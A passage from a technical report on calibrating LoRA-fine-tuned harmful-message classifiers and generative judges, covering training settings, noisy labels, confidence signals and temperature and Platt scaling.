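Apart from step size, a higher rank gives the model more freedom to fit its training data, including the mistakes in it. Ma's main experiment used 5,000 images, 20% of them with wrong labels. Test NLL was lowest at rank 1 (1.57) and highest at rank 64 (2.10), while full fine-tuning of the same matrices gave 1.98. NLL rose steeply over the ranks at which the model became able to fit the wrong labels, and ECE and the Brier score also got worse. When Ma trained for 80 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 40, the worst rank fell from 64 to 32.

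Most of that rise in NLL came from worse predictions, not overconfidence. When Ma applied temperature scaling, fitted on clean held-out data, the rise shrank only from 0.53 to 0.44. With correct training labels, the rise was mild, and temperature scaling removed about half of it.

These results favour a very low rank for small, noisy datasets, but they may not carry over to text. Ma also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 news articles, 20% of them mislabelled. Full fine-tuning of the same matrices had a lower NLL than LoRA at all twelve ranks tested. Rank 1 came within 0.061 of full fine-tuning's NLL while training less than 1% as many weights, and some ranks above 400 came slightly closer. A low rank is worth trying for a text classifier, but it may not do better than full fine-tuning.

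### Batch size and the choice of layers

The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update. With three passes through 10,000 messages, a batch size of 32 gives about 940 updates and a batch size of 256 gives about 120. The larger batch leaves smaller margins and lower confidence unless the developer raises the learning rate or trains for longer.

Large batches may hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On a 10,000-example dataset, Thinking Machines found that the gap between LoRA's higher loss and full fine-tuning's widened as batch size grew, and that raising the rank didn't help. The gap was small at a batch size of 32. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can usually avoid the problem by using them.

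Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, trained Llama-2 7B on mathematics problems and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. Batch size alone still changed LoRA's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The smallest batch was not always the best. The best size grew with the amount of training data but barely changed with the rank or between models of 7 and 13 billion weights. A team can therefore save compute by searching for a batch size with a smaller model and a low rank, provided it uses the full dataset. Lee and Lee measured only accuracy, so the effect on calibration is again an inference.

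Developers must also choose which matrices to adapt. Early users of LoRA applied it only to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Steele did this for the encoders. Thinking Machines found that adapting the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights, worked much better. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapting the feed-forward layers at rank 128 worked better than adapting the attention layers at rank 256, although the number of trained weights was about the same.

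An attention-only classifier is therefore likely to learn more slowly and be less confident after the same number of steps. It can still become overconfident. When Ma adapted only the attention matrices of an image classifier, the classifier still fitted almost all of its wrong labels once the rank was high enough.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Wrong training labels can make a classifier underconfident or overconfident. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of messages at random, but the messages are otherwise easy to classify. A model that learns the general pattern without memorising individual labels will have a confidence of about 0.8. It will be right almost every time when measured against correct labels, so it is underconfident by nearly 20 percentage points. If training continues until the model has memorised the wrong labels, its confidence approaches 1 and it makes more mistakes on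 similar messages, so it can become overconfident.

The labels in the test set matter just as much. If 20% of them are also wrong, the first model will look perfectly calibrated. The company should have several people check the labels in its validation and test data, even if it can't afford this for the training data.

In Ma's image experiments, the rise in NLL between rank 1 and the worst rank grew steadily as the share of wrong labels increased from 10% to 60%. The rise was also larger with human labelling mistakes than with the random ones in the main experiment.

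Disagreement between annotators is a different problem, because there may be no correct label. If 60 of 100 people consider a message harmful, 0.6 is arguably the right score. Training on the majority label pushes the score towards 1, which counts as correct on a test set of majority labels. The classifier can therefore be calibrated for predicting the majority label but overconfident for predicting a single reviewer's label. In Steele's experiments, which used a low learning rate, LoRA also fit disputed training items less closely than full fine-tuning did.

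### Do frozen weights preserve uncertainty?

One argument for LoRA is that it keeps the model close to its pre-trained state, which should preserve its uncertainty about unfamiliar text. Nair and Tao (2026) make a similar argument for the stability of small generative models in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*. They point out that the size of LoRA's change is at most (α/r) × ‖B‖ × ‖A‖, where the bars denote the size of a matrix, and conclude that the model stays in a trusted region around its original weights. But this limit is not fixed, because A and B can grow during training.

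Nair and Tao's experiments are not strong evidence for the argument either. They fine-tuned five models on 10,000 mathematics problems, with a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. For a model with 360 million weights, accuracy on problems similar to the training data was 11.5% before fine-tuning, 14.8% after LoRA and 9.2% after full fine-tuning. They conclude that full fine-tuning overwrites small models' existing knowledge. But for their smallest model, with 135 million weights, full fine-tuning also had a higher training loss than LoRA (about 0.82, compared with 0.74). If the model had fitted the new data too closely, its training loss should have been low. They tried only one learning rate for each method, and an unsuitable one could explain both results.

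LoRA can move the weights further than full fine-tuning. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, adapted image models using at most ten examples per class. They measured how far training moved the weights in each block of layers. The distance was 0.01 to 0.07 with full fine-tuning and 0.4 to 1.0 with LoRA, at least five times as far. Ma similarly found that full fine-tuning changed the weights less overall than full-rank LoRA did, but spread the change over more directions.

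A greater distance doesn't necessarily mean the model behaves more differently. Luo and colleagues also compared the models' features before and after training, and in the deepest layers LoRA had changed them less. This may be because a low-rank change affects only a few directions in the input, so it can be large and still leave most features nearly unchanged.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger movement makes LoRA more prone to overfitting, but their paired comparison doesn't support this. LoRA was more accurate on nine of the ten datasets, and its average accuracy was 0.85 points higher. They didn't measure calibration or test any text models.

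The frozen weights are therefore a poor reason to expect good calibration from LoRA, because the classifier computes its scores from W + (α/r)BA, not W alone. A more plausible reason is that LoRA preserves pretrained features, and He and colleagues found supporting evidence in LoRA's lower ECE on shifted data. But LoRA only slightly reduced their models' near-certainty on very unfamiliar text, so the company has to check confidence on such messages directly.

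### Choosing the settings

A reasonable starting point for LoRA is to adapt all the layers, with a rank of 8 or 16, an α of 32 and a batch size of 32. The learning rate is the first setting to search. If full fine-tuning normally uses 0.00002, the company could try 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0008 for LoRA. If the best result comes from either end of this range, the company should extend it.

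Several times per pass through the training data, the company should compute loss and accuracy on the training set, and NLL, accuracy and mean confidence on held-out data. It should keep the version of the model with the lowest held-out NLL. Accuracy is a poor stopping rule because it can stay level while confidence rises. In the example at the start of this section, NLL triples as the margin grows from 2.2 to 10, but accuracy doesn't change.

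Ma tested a procedure of this kind, using clean validation data to select the learning rate, the stopping point and the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training). This cut the rise in NLL between the best and worst ranks from 0.53 to 0.16. The procedure always selected a version of the model that had not yet fitted all its training labels.

A model may reach its lowest NLL before its best accuracy or ranking. A team that plans to rescale the scores after training should therefore save several versions during training and compare their NLL after rescaling. A later version that is overconfident but ranks messages better may then have the lowest NLL.

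Once the company has settled on a learning rate, it can try ranks of 1 and 32, searching for the learning rate again if α/r changes. It can then vary the batch size. The learning curves help show which setting is causing the problem.

| What the curves show | Likely fault | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss and held-out NLL are both still falling at the end, and confidence is below accuracy | Learning rate too low or too few steps | A higher rate, then more steps |
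| Training loss levels off well above that of full fine-tuning, even at LoRA's best rate | Too little capacity, too large a batch or too few layers adapted | All layers, a smaller batch, then a higher rank |
| Held-out NLL rises while accuracy stays level and confidence climbs | Too many steps for the amount of data | An earlier version of the model or more data |
| Held-out NLL rises and accuracy falls as training accuracy nears 100% | Memorised labels, probably including wrong ones | An earlier version, a lower rank and corrected labels |
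| Held-out NLL is lowest at the first check | Learning rate too high or checks too far apart | A lower rate and more frequent checks |
| Training loss jumps about or accuracy stays near chance | Unstable training if the loss jumps, or too low a rate if it barely moves | A lower rate in the first case, a higher one in the second |

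## Getting confidence from a generative judge

A model with a classification head has one obvious confidence score, but a generative judge, which gives its verdict as text, has several, and they often disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that one of a model's scores can be well calibrated while another is not. A developer who trains a judge with LoRA therefore has to choose a score before asking whether LoRA has damaged the judge's calibration.

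### Five sources of confidence

The most direct source is the label-token probability. The developer takes the logits of the two verdict words after "VERDICT:" and applies the softmax to those two alone:

p(harmful) = exp(z_harmful) / (exp(z_harmful) + exp(z_safe))

The developer can also show the judge its own verdict, ask whether the verdict is correct, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Researchers call this P(True). A simpler method is verbalized confidence, in which the judge states its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100 next to its verdict. The developer can also run the judge several times with random sampling and count how many verdicts agree.

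A linear probe uses a judge's hidden state, rather than its words, to predict whether its verdict is right. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a trained weight and adds up the results. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used the hidden state at the last token and chose the weights that minimised the Brier score on verdicts they could check.

| Signal | Extra cost per message | Access needed |
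|---|---|---|
| Label-token probability | None | Logits or log-probabilities |
| P(True) | One or more short runs | Logits or log-probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | A few tokens | Text only |
| Agreement among samples | Often nine more full answers | Text only, with random sampling |
| Linear probe | Almost none after training | Hidden states, and labelled verdicts to train on |

A company that runs its own open-weight judge can use all five, but one that uses a judge through a provider's API may get only text. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models returned no log-probabilities as of March 2026, and that OpenAI's reasoning models returned none when reasoning was on. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

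### One message, three scores

Suppose the judge reads the message "You'll regret posting that", writes a short rationale and gives the verdict "harmful". At the start of the verdict, "harmful" has a probability of 0.582 and "safe" has 0.018, so the label-token probability is 0.582 / (0.582 + 0.018) = 0.97. The judge's output gives a confidence of 80%. When the company runs the judge ten times on this message, seven of the verdicts are "harmful".

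With a threshold of 0.8, the message goes to the reviewer if we take confidence from the label tokens, but not if we use the agreement score. The stated 80% equals the threshold, so the result depends on whether the rule is "above 0.8" or "at least 0.8".

The label tokens and the samples differ because the judge could have written other rationales. Its overall probability of answering "harmful" is an average over all of them:

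p(harmful) = Σᵣ p(r) × p(harmful | r)

where r is a rationale. The 0.97 is p(harmful | r) for the one rationale that the judge wrote. If seven rationales in ten lead to "harmful" with probability 0.97 and the other three lead to "safe" with the same probability, the average is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.69. Most of the doubt is about which rationale the judge will write, and by the time it reaches the verdict the label tokens no longer show that doubt.

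If a judge answers without first writing a rationale, sampling it ten times at temperature 1 only gives a noisy estimate of the label-token probability, which the company could have read directly. Lower temperatures also distort the estimate. At 0.7, a common setting, a label-token probability of 0.80 gives an expected agreement of about 0.88.

With only ten samples, a result of seven out of ten is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The smallest score above zero is 0.1, so ten samples can't support a threshold of 0.048, which is the right one when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

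The company still has to check the calibration of whichever score it chooses on labelled messages.

### Problems with label tokens

In the example, the two verdict words had only 60% of the probability. The rest went to other continuations, such as "Harmful" with a capital letter or "This message". The renormalised score doesn't show this. If the two words had probabilities of 0.0097 and 0.0003, the score would again be 0.97, even though the judge would almost never write either word. The developer should add up the probabilities of the common spellings of each verdict and record the total. A low total means the prompt or the training hasn't established the answer format.

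A model may also prefer a particular word regardless of the question. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 50,000 Yelp reviews that gave little sign of the author's gender, then asked it to guess the gender. The fully fine-tuned model answered "Yes" for more than 99% of the reviews, while the LoRA model preferred "No" for 99%. Swapping the meanings of "Yes" and "No" didn't change these preferences, so they aren't evidence that the two methods taught opposite beliefs. The problem also persisted with lettered options, a different option order, rare symbols and another base model. Using "male" and "female" as the answers reduced it.

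Ding and colleagues trained these models to predict the text of reviews, so nothing in the training penalised a fixed preference for one answer. Training on "safe" and "harmful" labels does penalise it, so this result doesn't show that LoRA makes a safety judge say "No". The risk is greater for a judge that is only prompted, or one fine-tuned for a different task. A quick check is to ask both "Is this message harmful?" and "Is this message safe?" and see whether the two probabilities of "Yes" add up to about 1.

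The rationale causes a problem that is harder to fix. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and then a verdict in JSON. The model checked news summaries against their articles (SummEval), general claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) and scientific claims against abstracts (SciFact). Between 99.4% and 100% of the verdict-token probabilities were above 0.999.

Qi and colleagues describe this confidence as effectively constant. A constant would have a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and the label tokens came close to that on FEVER (0.523) and SciFact (0.511). On SummEval, however, they scored 0.371, which means errors tended to get slightly higher confidence than correct predictions. The same happened with three Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, which scored between 0.32 and 0.49. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence.

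The problem doesn't affect every task. On seven checks from a system at the job site Indeed, GPT-4.1-mini's label-token probabilities had ROC-AUCs between 0.602 and 0.995. They did better than verbalized confidence on three of the four checks where Qi and colleagues measured both, with a ROC-AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.851 on one of them. A developer should therefore look at the distribution of scores before rejecting label tokens. If nearly all the scores are above 0.999, the developer can ask for the verdict before the rationale, at some risk to accuracy, or average the label-token probability over several rationales.

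Qi and colleagues instead measured confidence from the rationale. Their method computes, for example, the share of reasoning steps that agree with the final verdict and the share of quoted text that appears in the source. A small regression model, fitted to labelled verdicts, turns these features into a confidence score. The score's ROC-AUC on the three public datasets was 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.56 to 0.70 with the Qwen models. But the method depends on having a source to check against, and it scored only 0.459 on a check for overpromising, which is closer to judging a message's tone.

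### Problems with asking the judge

Earlier research cited by Hsiao found that verbalized confidence tends to cluster on a few round numbers. If a judge only writes 80, 90, 95 or 100, the company has few thresholds to choose from. It could have time to review 500 messages and find 2,000 tied at 95.

A developer with access to the logits can break these ties. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, ask for a single digit k from 0 to 9, where 7 means 70% to 80%, and average over the probabilities of all ten digits:

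confidence = Σₖ p(k) × (k + 0.5)/10

If the judge gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4, it writes "8", but its confidence under this formula is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.81.

The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. Hsiao compared a plain scoring guide with a prompt that also warned the judge about past overconfidence and asked it to argue both sides before deciding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the longer prompt reduced calibration error from 8.9 to 3.8 points on a collection of fact-checking tasks. So a company that rewrites its prompt changes its scores, even if it keeps the same model.

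P(True) has a different weakness, because models tend to affirm whatever answer they see. Hedna and colleagues compare the answer with alternatives:

normalised P(True) = exp(P(a)/τ) / Σₓ exp(P(x)/τ)

Here P(a) is the probability of "True" for the judge's answer a, the sum covers that answer and the alternatives, and τ is a constant set for each model. If the judge gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for the verdict "harmful" and 0.6 for the verdict "safe", the raw score of 0.9 is too high. With τ = 0.7, the normalised score is 0.61. For Llama 3.2-3B on 2,000 questions, normalising reduced ECE from 16.1 to 6.5 points.

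The formula also limits how confident a judge can be. Because P(x) never exceeds 1, the highest score with two possible verdicts is 0.81 at τ = 0.7 and 0.58 at τ = 3.0, the value Hedna and colleagues used for Llama 3.1-8B. At either setting, a judge that is right 95% of the time would look badly underconfident, so a safety team would need to choose a much smaller τ using its own data.

### Tests on judges

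In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, with one correct answer and one subtly wrong answer in each pair. They measured confidence by verbalized confidence, agreement among ten samples and label-token probability, and found overconfidence with all three. For GPT-4o, the ECEs were 39, 47 and 45 points in that order. Qwen3-235B had the lowest ECE for verbalized confidence, at 11.8 points, and the highest accuracy, at 77%.

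The worst results may exaggerate the problem. Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, although guessing between two answers should give 50%. The scoring rule probably required more than one correct choice, such as choosing the correct answer in both orders. Label-token confidence in a two-way choice can't fall below 0.5, so at 20% accuracy the ECE is at least 30 points even if the model isn't overconfident about any single choice. Tian and colleagues report an ECE of 65 points for these label tokens.

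Radharapu and colleagues report much lower calibration errors on a larger version of JudgeBench with 620 pairs. Verbalized confidence from a Llama model with 70 billion weights had an ECE of 14.5 points, compared with 47.4 for Llama-3.3-70B in the study by Tian and colleagues. Differences in prompts, scoring rules and perhaps model versions could contribute to this gap, so ECEs from different judge studies aren't directly comparable.

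They mainly compared linear probes with the signals that need only text. They trained the probes on PPE, a dataset of about 23,000 pairs of answers, and tested them on JudgeBench, which is hard, and RewardBench, which is easier and consists largely of chat and human preferences. The table gives the ECE in points for their two smallest judges, Llama 8B with a prompt and J1 Llama 8B, which is fine-tuned from the same model.

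| Signal | Llama 8B, JudgeBench | Llama 8B, RewardBench | J1 8B, JudgeBench | J1 8B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 18.8 | 3.8 | 26.3 | 0.7 |
| Majority of ten samples | 17.1 | 5.9 | 25.9 | 7.5 |
| Linear probe | 11.9 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 19.0 |

The fine-tuned judge's verbalized confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench but is off by 26 points on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that it is high on both benchmarks, which happens to suit RewardBench because it is easy. The probe, by contrast, is too cautious on RewardBench. It used about a tenth as much compute as sampling.

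The probe's advantage also depends on the measure. Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy from the lowest score to the highest and takes the widest swing in the running total. By that measure, the probe and the majority vote were nearly equal for the prompted Llama 8B on JudgeBench, at 0.072 and 0.076. For the fine-tuned judge, the probe was still clearly better, at 0.122 compared with 0.271.

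Newer proprietary models may be better at stating their confidence. Hsiao tested up to 18 models but compared verbalized confidence with G-Eval only on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because no other leading family still returned log-probabilities. G-Eval prompts the model for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. In the two GPT-5 models, verbalized confidence held up better than G-Eval on the more subjective qualities of a summary, where human experts disagree more.

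This is weak evidence about a small fine-tuned judge. Hsiao measured agreement with the experts' ranking of summaries, not calibration, and the two methods used different prompts and rating scales. The longer prompt also significantly reduced the accuracy of the pre-2025 models, and it might do the same to a judge with 4 billion weights.

### Where to read the score

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that a comparison between two confidence signals can easily change. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on four question-answering datasets, for 20 combinations in total. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its verbalized confidence and the correctness label fixed. They changed only the text in front of the answer when they measured the probability of its tokens.

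The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The difference in ECE between token and verbalized confidence changed by 28.7 points on average, almost as much as the initial difference of 30.4 points. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the signal with the lower ECE changed. The ROC-AUC of the token score also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, overtaking verbalized confidence, which stayed at 0.702.

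Most of the shift came from the instruction. After a bare question, a model might answer in a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability even if the model would almost always state the same fact. This should be less of a problem for a judge with two fixed verdict words, but the developer should still read the label-token probabilities in exactly the prompt that the judge will use in production. Anyone comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning should use the same prompt and the same signal for both, because changing the prompt can easily make a bigger difference than the few points that usually separate the two methods.

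Kim and Kang also asked the models how likely it was that answers the models hadn't written were correct. The stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, so it may also be unreliable when one model rates another's verdicts.

### What fine-tuning does to each signal

Training a judge to write only "safe" or "harmful" applies the loss directly to the probability of the label token. This rewards accurate probabilities, though the judge can still become overconfident if it trains for too long. If the training examples include a rationale before the label, the loss rewards an accurate label probability only given that rationale.

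Verbalized confidence gets no such guidance unless the training examples include it. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measured how fine-tuning changes it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors, on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician. They then gave it multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. They compared standard fine-tuning and LoRA with their own method, FINCH, which lowers the learning rate when the training loss is high. The table shows changes from the original model in points. A positive change in the Brier score means it got worse.

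| Training task | Measure on TruthfulQA | Standard | LoRA | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Accuracy | −13.9 | −16.4 | −2.6 |
| | Brier score | +14.7 | +14.9 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry | Accuracy | −5.9 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| | Brier score | +1.4 | +5.2 | +2.6 |
| Galician | Accuracy | −7.8 | −10.7 | −4.0 |
| | Brier score | +6.2 | +12.7 | +3.3 |

LoRA worsened the Brier score at least as much as standard fine-tuning on all three tasks, so freezing the original weights didn't protect verbalized confidence. But the largest increases may come from lower accuracy rather than from the model getting worse at judging its own answers. A model that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so for such a model, a 13.9-point drop in accuracy would account for nearly all of the 14.7-point increase. LoRA's chemistry result is stronger evidence that the model's judgment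 got worse, because the Brier score rose by 5.2 points while accuracy hardly changed.

There are other reasons for caution. Prashant and colleagues tried only four learning rates for LoRA, each ten times the last, and chose between them by performance on the new task. In the Galician results, standard fine-tuning has the same three reliability figures as another method, which may be a copying error. The test also used a task the model hadn't trained on, so a judge's stated confidence in the kind of verdict it was trained to give could behave differently.

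*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) looks at token probabilities and agreement among samples. It covers six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and 12 scores, or 216 combinations. It uses the word "calibration" but actually measures ranking, or how well a score picks out low-quality answers. It reports that fine-tuning made ranking worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, and concludes that nobody can predict the direction of the change.

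That even split may be partly due to a sign error. Average token probability measures confidence and average token entropy measures uncertainty, so the two should agree once the sign of one is reversed. For one model on question answering, the study lists a change of +0.626 for probability and −0.638 for entropy, and most of its other paired results also have opposite signs and similar sizes. The study seems to count some improvements in the uncertainty scores as deteriorations. Considered alone, token probability got better at ranking in 13 of its 18 combinations, including all six for question answering, and four of the five deteriorations were in mathematics. Hu and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning improved most confidence signals on question answering.

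The judges in the study by Radharapu and colleagues can be compared before and after fine-tuning on two signals, verbalized confidence and majority vote. On the PPE questions with a correct answer, the ECE of verbalized confidence rose from 17.4 to 21.3 points for Llama 8B, fell from 13.1 to 7.4 for Llama 70B and stayed near 10.7 for Qwen 32B. The ECE of the majority vote rose from 15.4 to 26.1 for Llama 8B and fell for the two larger models. These results suggest that fine-tuning may harm the calibration of small judges more than that of large ones, but they include only one small model and don't isolate the effect of LoRA. None of these studies measured label-token probability and verbalized confidence in the same judge before and after LoRA.

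A linear probe needs retraining after any fine-tuning, since the hidden states it reads will have changed.

### Training a judge to state its confidence

A developer can train verbalized confidence directly, but using "100" as the target when the judge is right and "0" when it is wrong fails with the ordinary training loss. If the judge is right on 70% of a certain kind of message, it learns to give "100" a probability of 0.7 and "0" a probability of 0.3. It then writes the more likely number, 100.

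Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, solve this with a different loss. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model writes the number i, with N = 100, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

If the true chance of being right is η, the expected loss is

Σᵢ qᵢ × [(i/N − η)² + η(1 − η)]

The second term in the brackets is the same for every number, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to η, which is 70 in the example. The method needs only right-or-wrong labels, not repeated sampling.

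Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The table gives the ECE, in points, of the models' verbalized confidence.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 4.1 | 22.6 | 12.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 67.7 | 10.3 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
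| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 | 42.1 | 31.5 | 25.4 |

The improvement only partly carried over to new datasets, and Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on. A safety team would have to repeat the test with its own judge.

Other methods use the model's own consistency as the target. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) sampled several answers to each question, computed the share that were correct, and used LoRA to train the model to state that share. It applied the loss only to the confidence tokens, not to the reasoning or the answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training reduced the NLL of Llama-3-8B's stated confidence from 4.987 to 0.498. A model that always stated 50% would score 0.693, so the original confidence was far worse than an uninformative guess.

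Training a model to state its confidence can fail if the training examples are poorly chosen. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment that used LoRA to train Gemma 3 4B to state how often its sampled answers agreed. The original plan left out 893 of the 2,000 questions because the model's most common answer to them was wrong. The remaining targets varied too little and the training failed, but it worked better after the researchers put those questions back. A team would have a similar problem if it trained confidence on the same messages its judge learned from. The judge would be right on nearly all of them and would learn to state high confidence on every message, so the team should use messages the judge hasn't seen.

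Hedna and colleagues' method, SECL, uses no labels and trains the model while it is in use. When the incoming questions seem to change in kind, SECL starts a burst of training on 50 questions. For each one, it compares the model's stated confidence with the original model's normalised P(True). If the two clearly differ, a LoRA update moves the stated confidence part of the way towards P(True), by at most 0.075.

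Across four models with 2 to 8 billion weights, SECL reduced ECE by 56% to 78%. For Llama 3.2-3B, ECE fell from 17.0 to 5.0 points, below the 6.5 of the signal it learned from. However, Hedna and colleagues chose these four models because their normalised P(True) was already better calibrated than their stated confidence. With four alternative answers and τ = 0.7, that signal, which serves as the training target, can never exceed 0.51. Lowering every confidence towards such a target reduces ECE when a model is often wrong, but it could make an accurate safety judge underconfident. A fixed threshold is also harder to maintain when the judge keeps changing during use.

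### Which signal to use

A company that fine-tunes its own small judge has access to the logits, so it should normally start with the label-token probability. It works best to train the judge to give a one-word verdict first, and to read the score at that word using the production prompt. The company should check that the verdict words together have nearly all the probability and that the scores aren't all close to 0 or 1. It can then use held-out messages to correct any remaining overconfidence.

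If the judge needs to write a rationale to be accurate, the company can compare a linear probe with the average label-token probability over several rationales. The average needs no training, but the probe is cheaper to run. The probe needs labelled verdicts on both easy and hard messages, or it may be too cautious on the easy ones. To save money, the company can sample extra rationales only for messages whose first score falls near the threshold, provided the first scores aren't saturated near 0 or 1.

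Without logits, the company can either ask the judge to state its confidence (verbalized confidence) or measure agreement among several samples. For a recent large model, verbalized confidence is a reasonable first choice, with a prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 100 and for arguments on both sides. For an older or smaller model, the company should test both methods on a few hundred labelled messages, which is enough to reveal errors of ten points or more. Measuring agreement is worth the extra computation only if the judge writes a rationale and its verdict varies from run to run. If all ten samples agree on nearly every message, including the ones the judge gets wrong, more samples won't help.

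## Correcting scores after training

A team can correct a badly calibrated classifier without retraining it by fitting a small function that turns each raw score into a better probability. The function is fitted on labelled messages the classifier hasn't seen. It takes only the classifier's final scores as input, so it works the same way after LoRA and full fine-tuning, and whether the scores come from a classification head or the label tokens of a generative judge.

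### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number, T. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it. To find T, the messaging company runs the finished classifier on n held-out messages, saves the logits, and searches for the value that gives the lowest NLL:

NLL(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log softmax(zᵢ/T)[yᵢ]

Here zᵢ denotes the logits of message i, and the bracket selects the probability of its true label yᵢ. In production, the company divides all logits by T before applying the softmax. It then measures NLL and ECE on messages not used in the fit.

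Suppose the logits of the two labels differ by 4 on each of 100 held-out messages, which gives a confidence of 0.982, but the classifier labels only 88 of them correctly. The NLL is 0.498 at T = 1, 0.367 at T = 2 and 0.394 at T = 3. With T = 2 the difference becomes 2 and the confidence 0.881, close to the accuracy of 0.88. If the company keeps its review threshold at 0.8, only messages with a raw score above 0.94 now reach the reviewer. In real data the logit difference varies between messages, so T is a compromise.

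Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so almost any search method will find the minimum. They also show that the company doesn't need the logits. With two labels, it can correct a probability p directly:

p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Temperature scaling can help when a provider returns only probabilities, as long as the provider doesn't round them too much. A score rounded to 1.00 stays at 1.00 whatever the temperature T is.

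The method fails if the classifier gets every held-out message right. The NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the correction pushes every score to 0 or 1. This can easily happen with a small sample. A classifier that is 99% accurate has about a 13% chance of making no errors on 200 messages. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either keeping T at 1 or above, so that the correction can never raise confidence, or adding a little regularisation to the fit.

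The number of errors in the sample therefore matters more than its size. In the example above, 200 messages would contain about 24 errors, and the 95% interval for the corrected confidence would run from about 0.83 to 0.92. With 1,000 messages it would run from about 0.86 to 0.90. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), a study of biomedical classifiers, reports that temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 1.1 to 4.2, but warns that the smaller reductions aren't reliable because they come from 200 examples. For one model the best temperature was 4.64 at 16-bit precision and 4.01 after compression to 8 or 4 bits. A company that compresses its classifier should therefore fit T again afterwards.

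### A lean towards one label

With two labels, dividing the logits by T changes neither the predicted labels nor how the messages rank by score. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows that changing the temperature of models that answer yes or no changed their ECE but left ROC-AUC almost the same.

Temperature scaling therefore can't correct a classifier that leans towards "harmful". Suppose half of the messages have a logit difference of +2 (harmful minus safe) and 60% of them are harmful, while the other half have a difference of −2 and 2% are harmful. The classifier is right on 60% of the first half and 98% of the second, or 79% overall. The best temperature is about 1.5, which gives every prediction a confidence of 0.79. The ECE of the confidence is now zero, but the harm scores are 0.79 and 0.21, both 19 points above the correct values of 0.60 and 0.02.

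Platt scaling corrects this by adding an intercept. If z is the logit difference, it computes

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

and chooses a and b to minimise NLL on held-out data. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. In the example, a = 1.07 and b = −1.74 reproduce the true rates exactly. The cut-off of 0.5 now falls at a raw logit difference of 1.6 instead of 0, so a message with a difference of 1, for example, would change from "harmful" to "safe". Any linear correction that removes a lean can change labels in this way, because, as Mattei and Loureiro prove, temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes a predicted label. The order of the messages by harm score stays the same as long as a is positive.

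The precision of the intercept depends mainly on the number of examples with the rarer label, which here is harmful messages. Its standard error is at least 1 divided by the square root of the number of harmful messages in the sample. With 10 harmful messages, a corrected score of 0.50 could easily belong at 0.42 or 0.58, however many safe messages the company has labelled. With 50, the range is about 0.46 to 0.54. A few hundred labels are enough for Platt scaling if each class has at least 50. If the company deliberately labels extra harmful messages, the intercept will be wrong unless it weights them back to their natural share.

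### Isotonic regression

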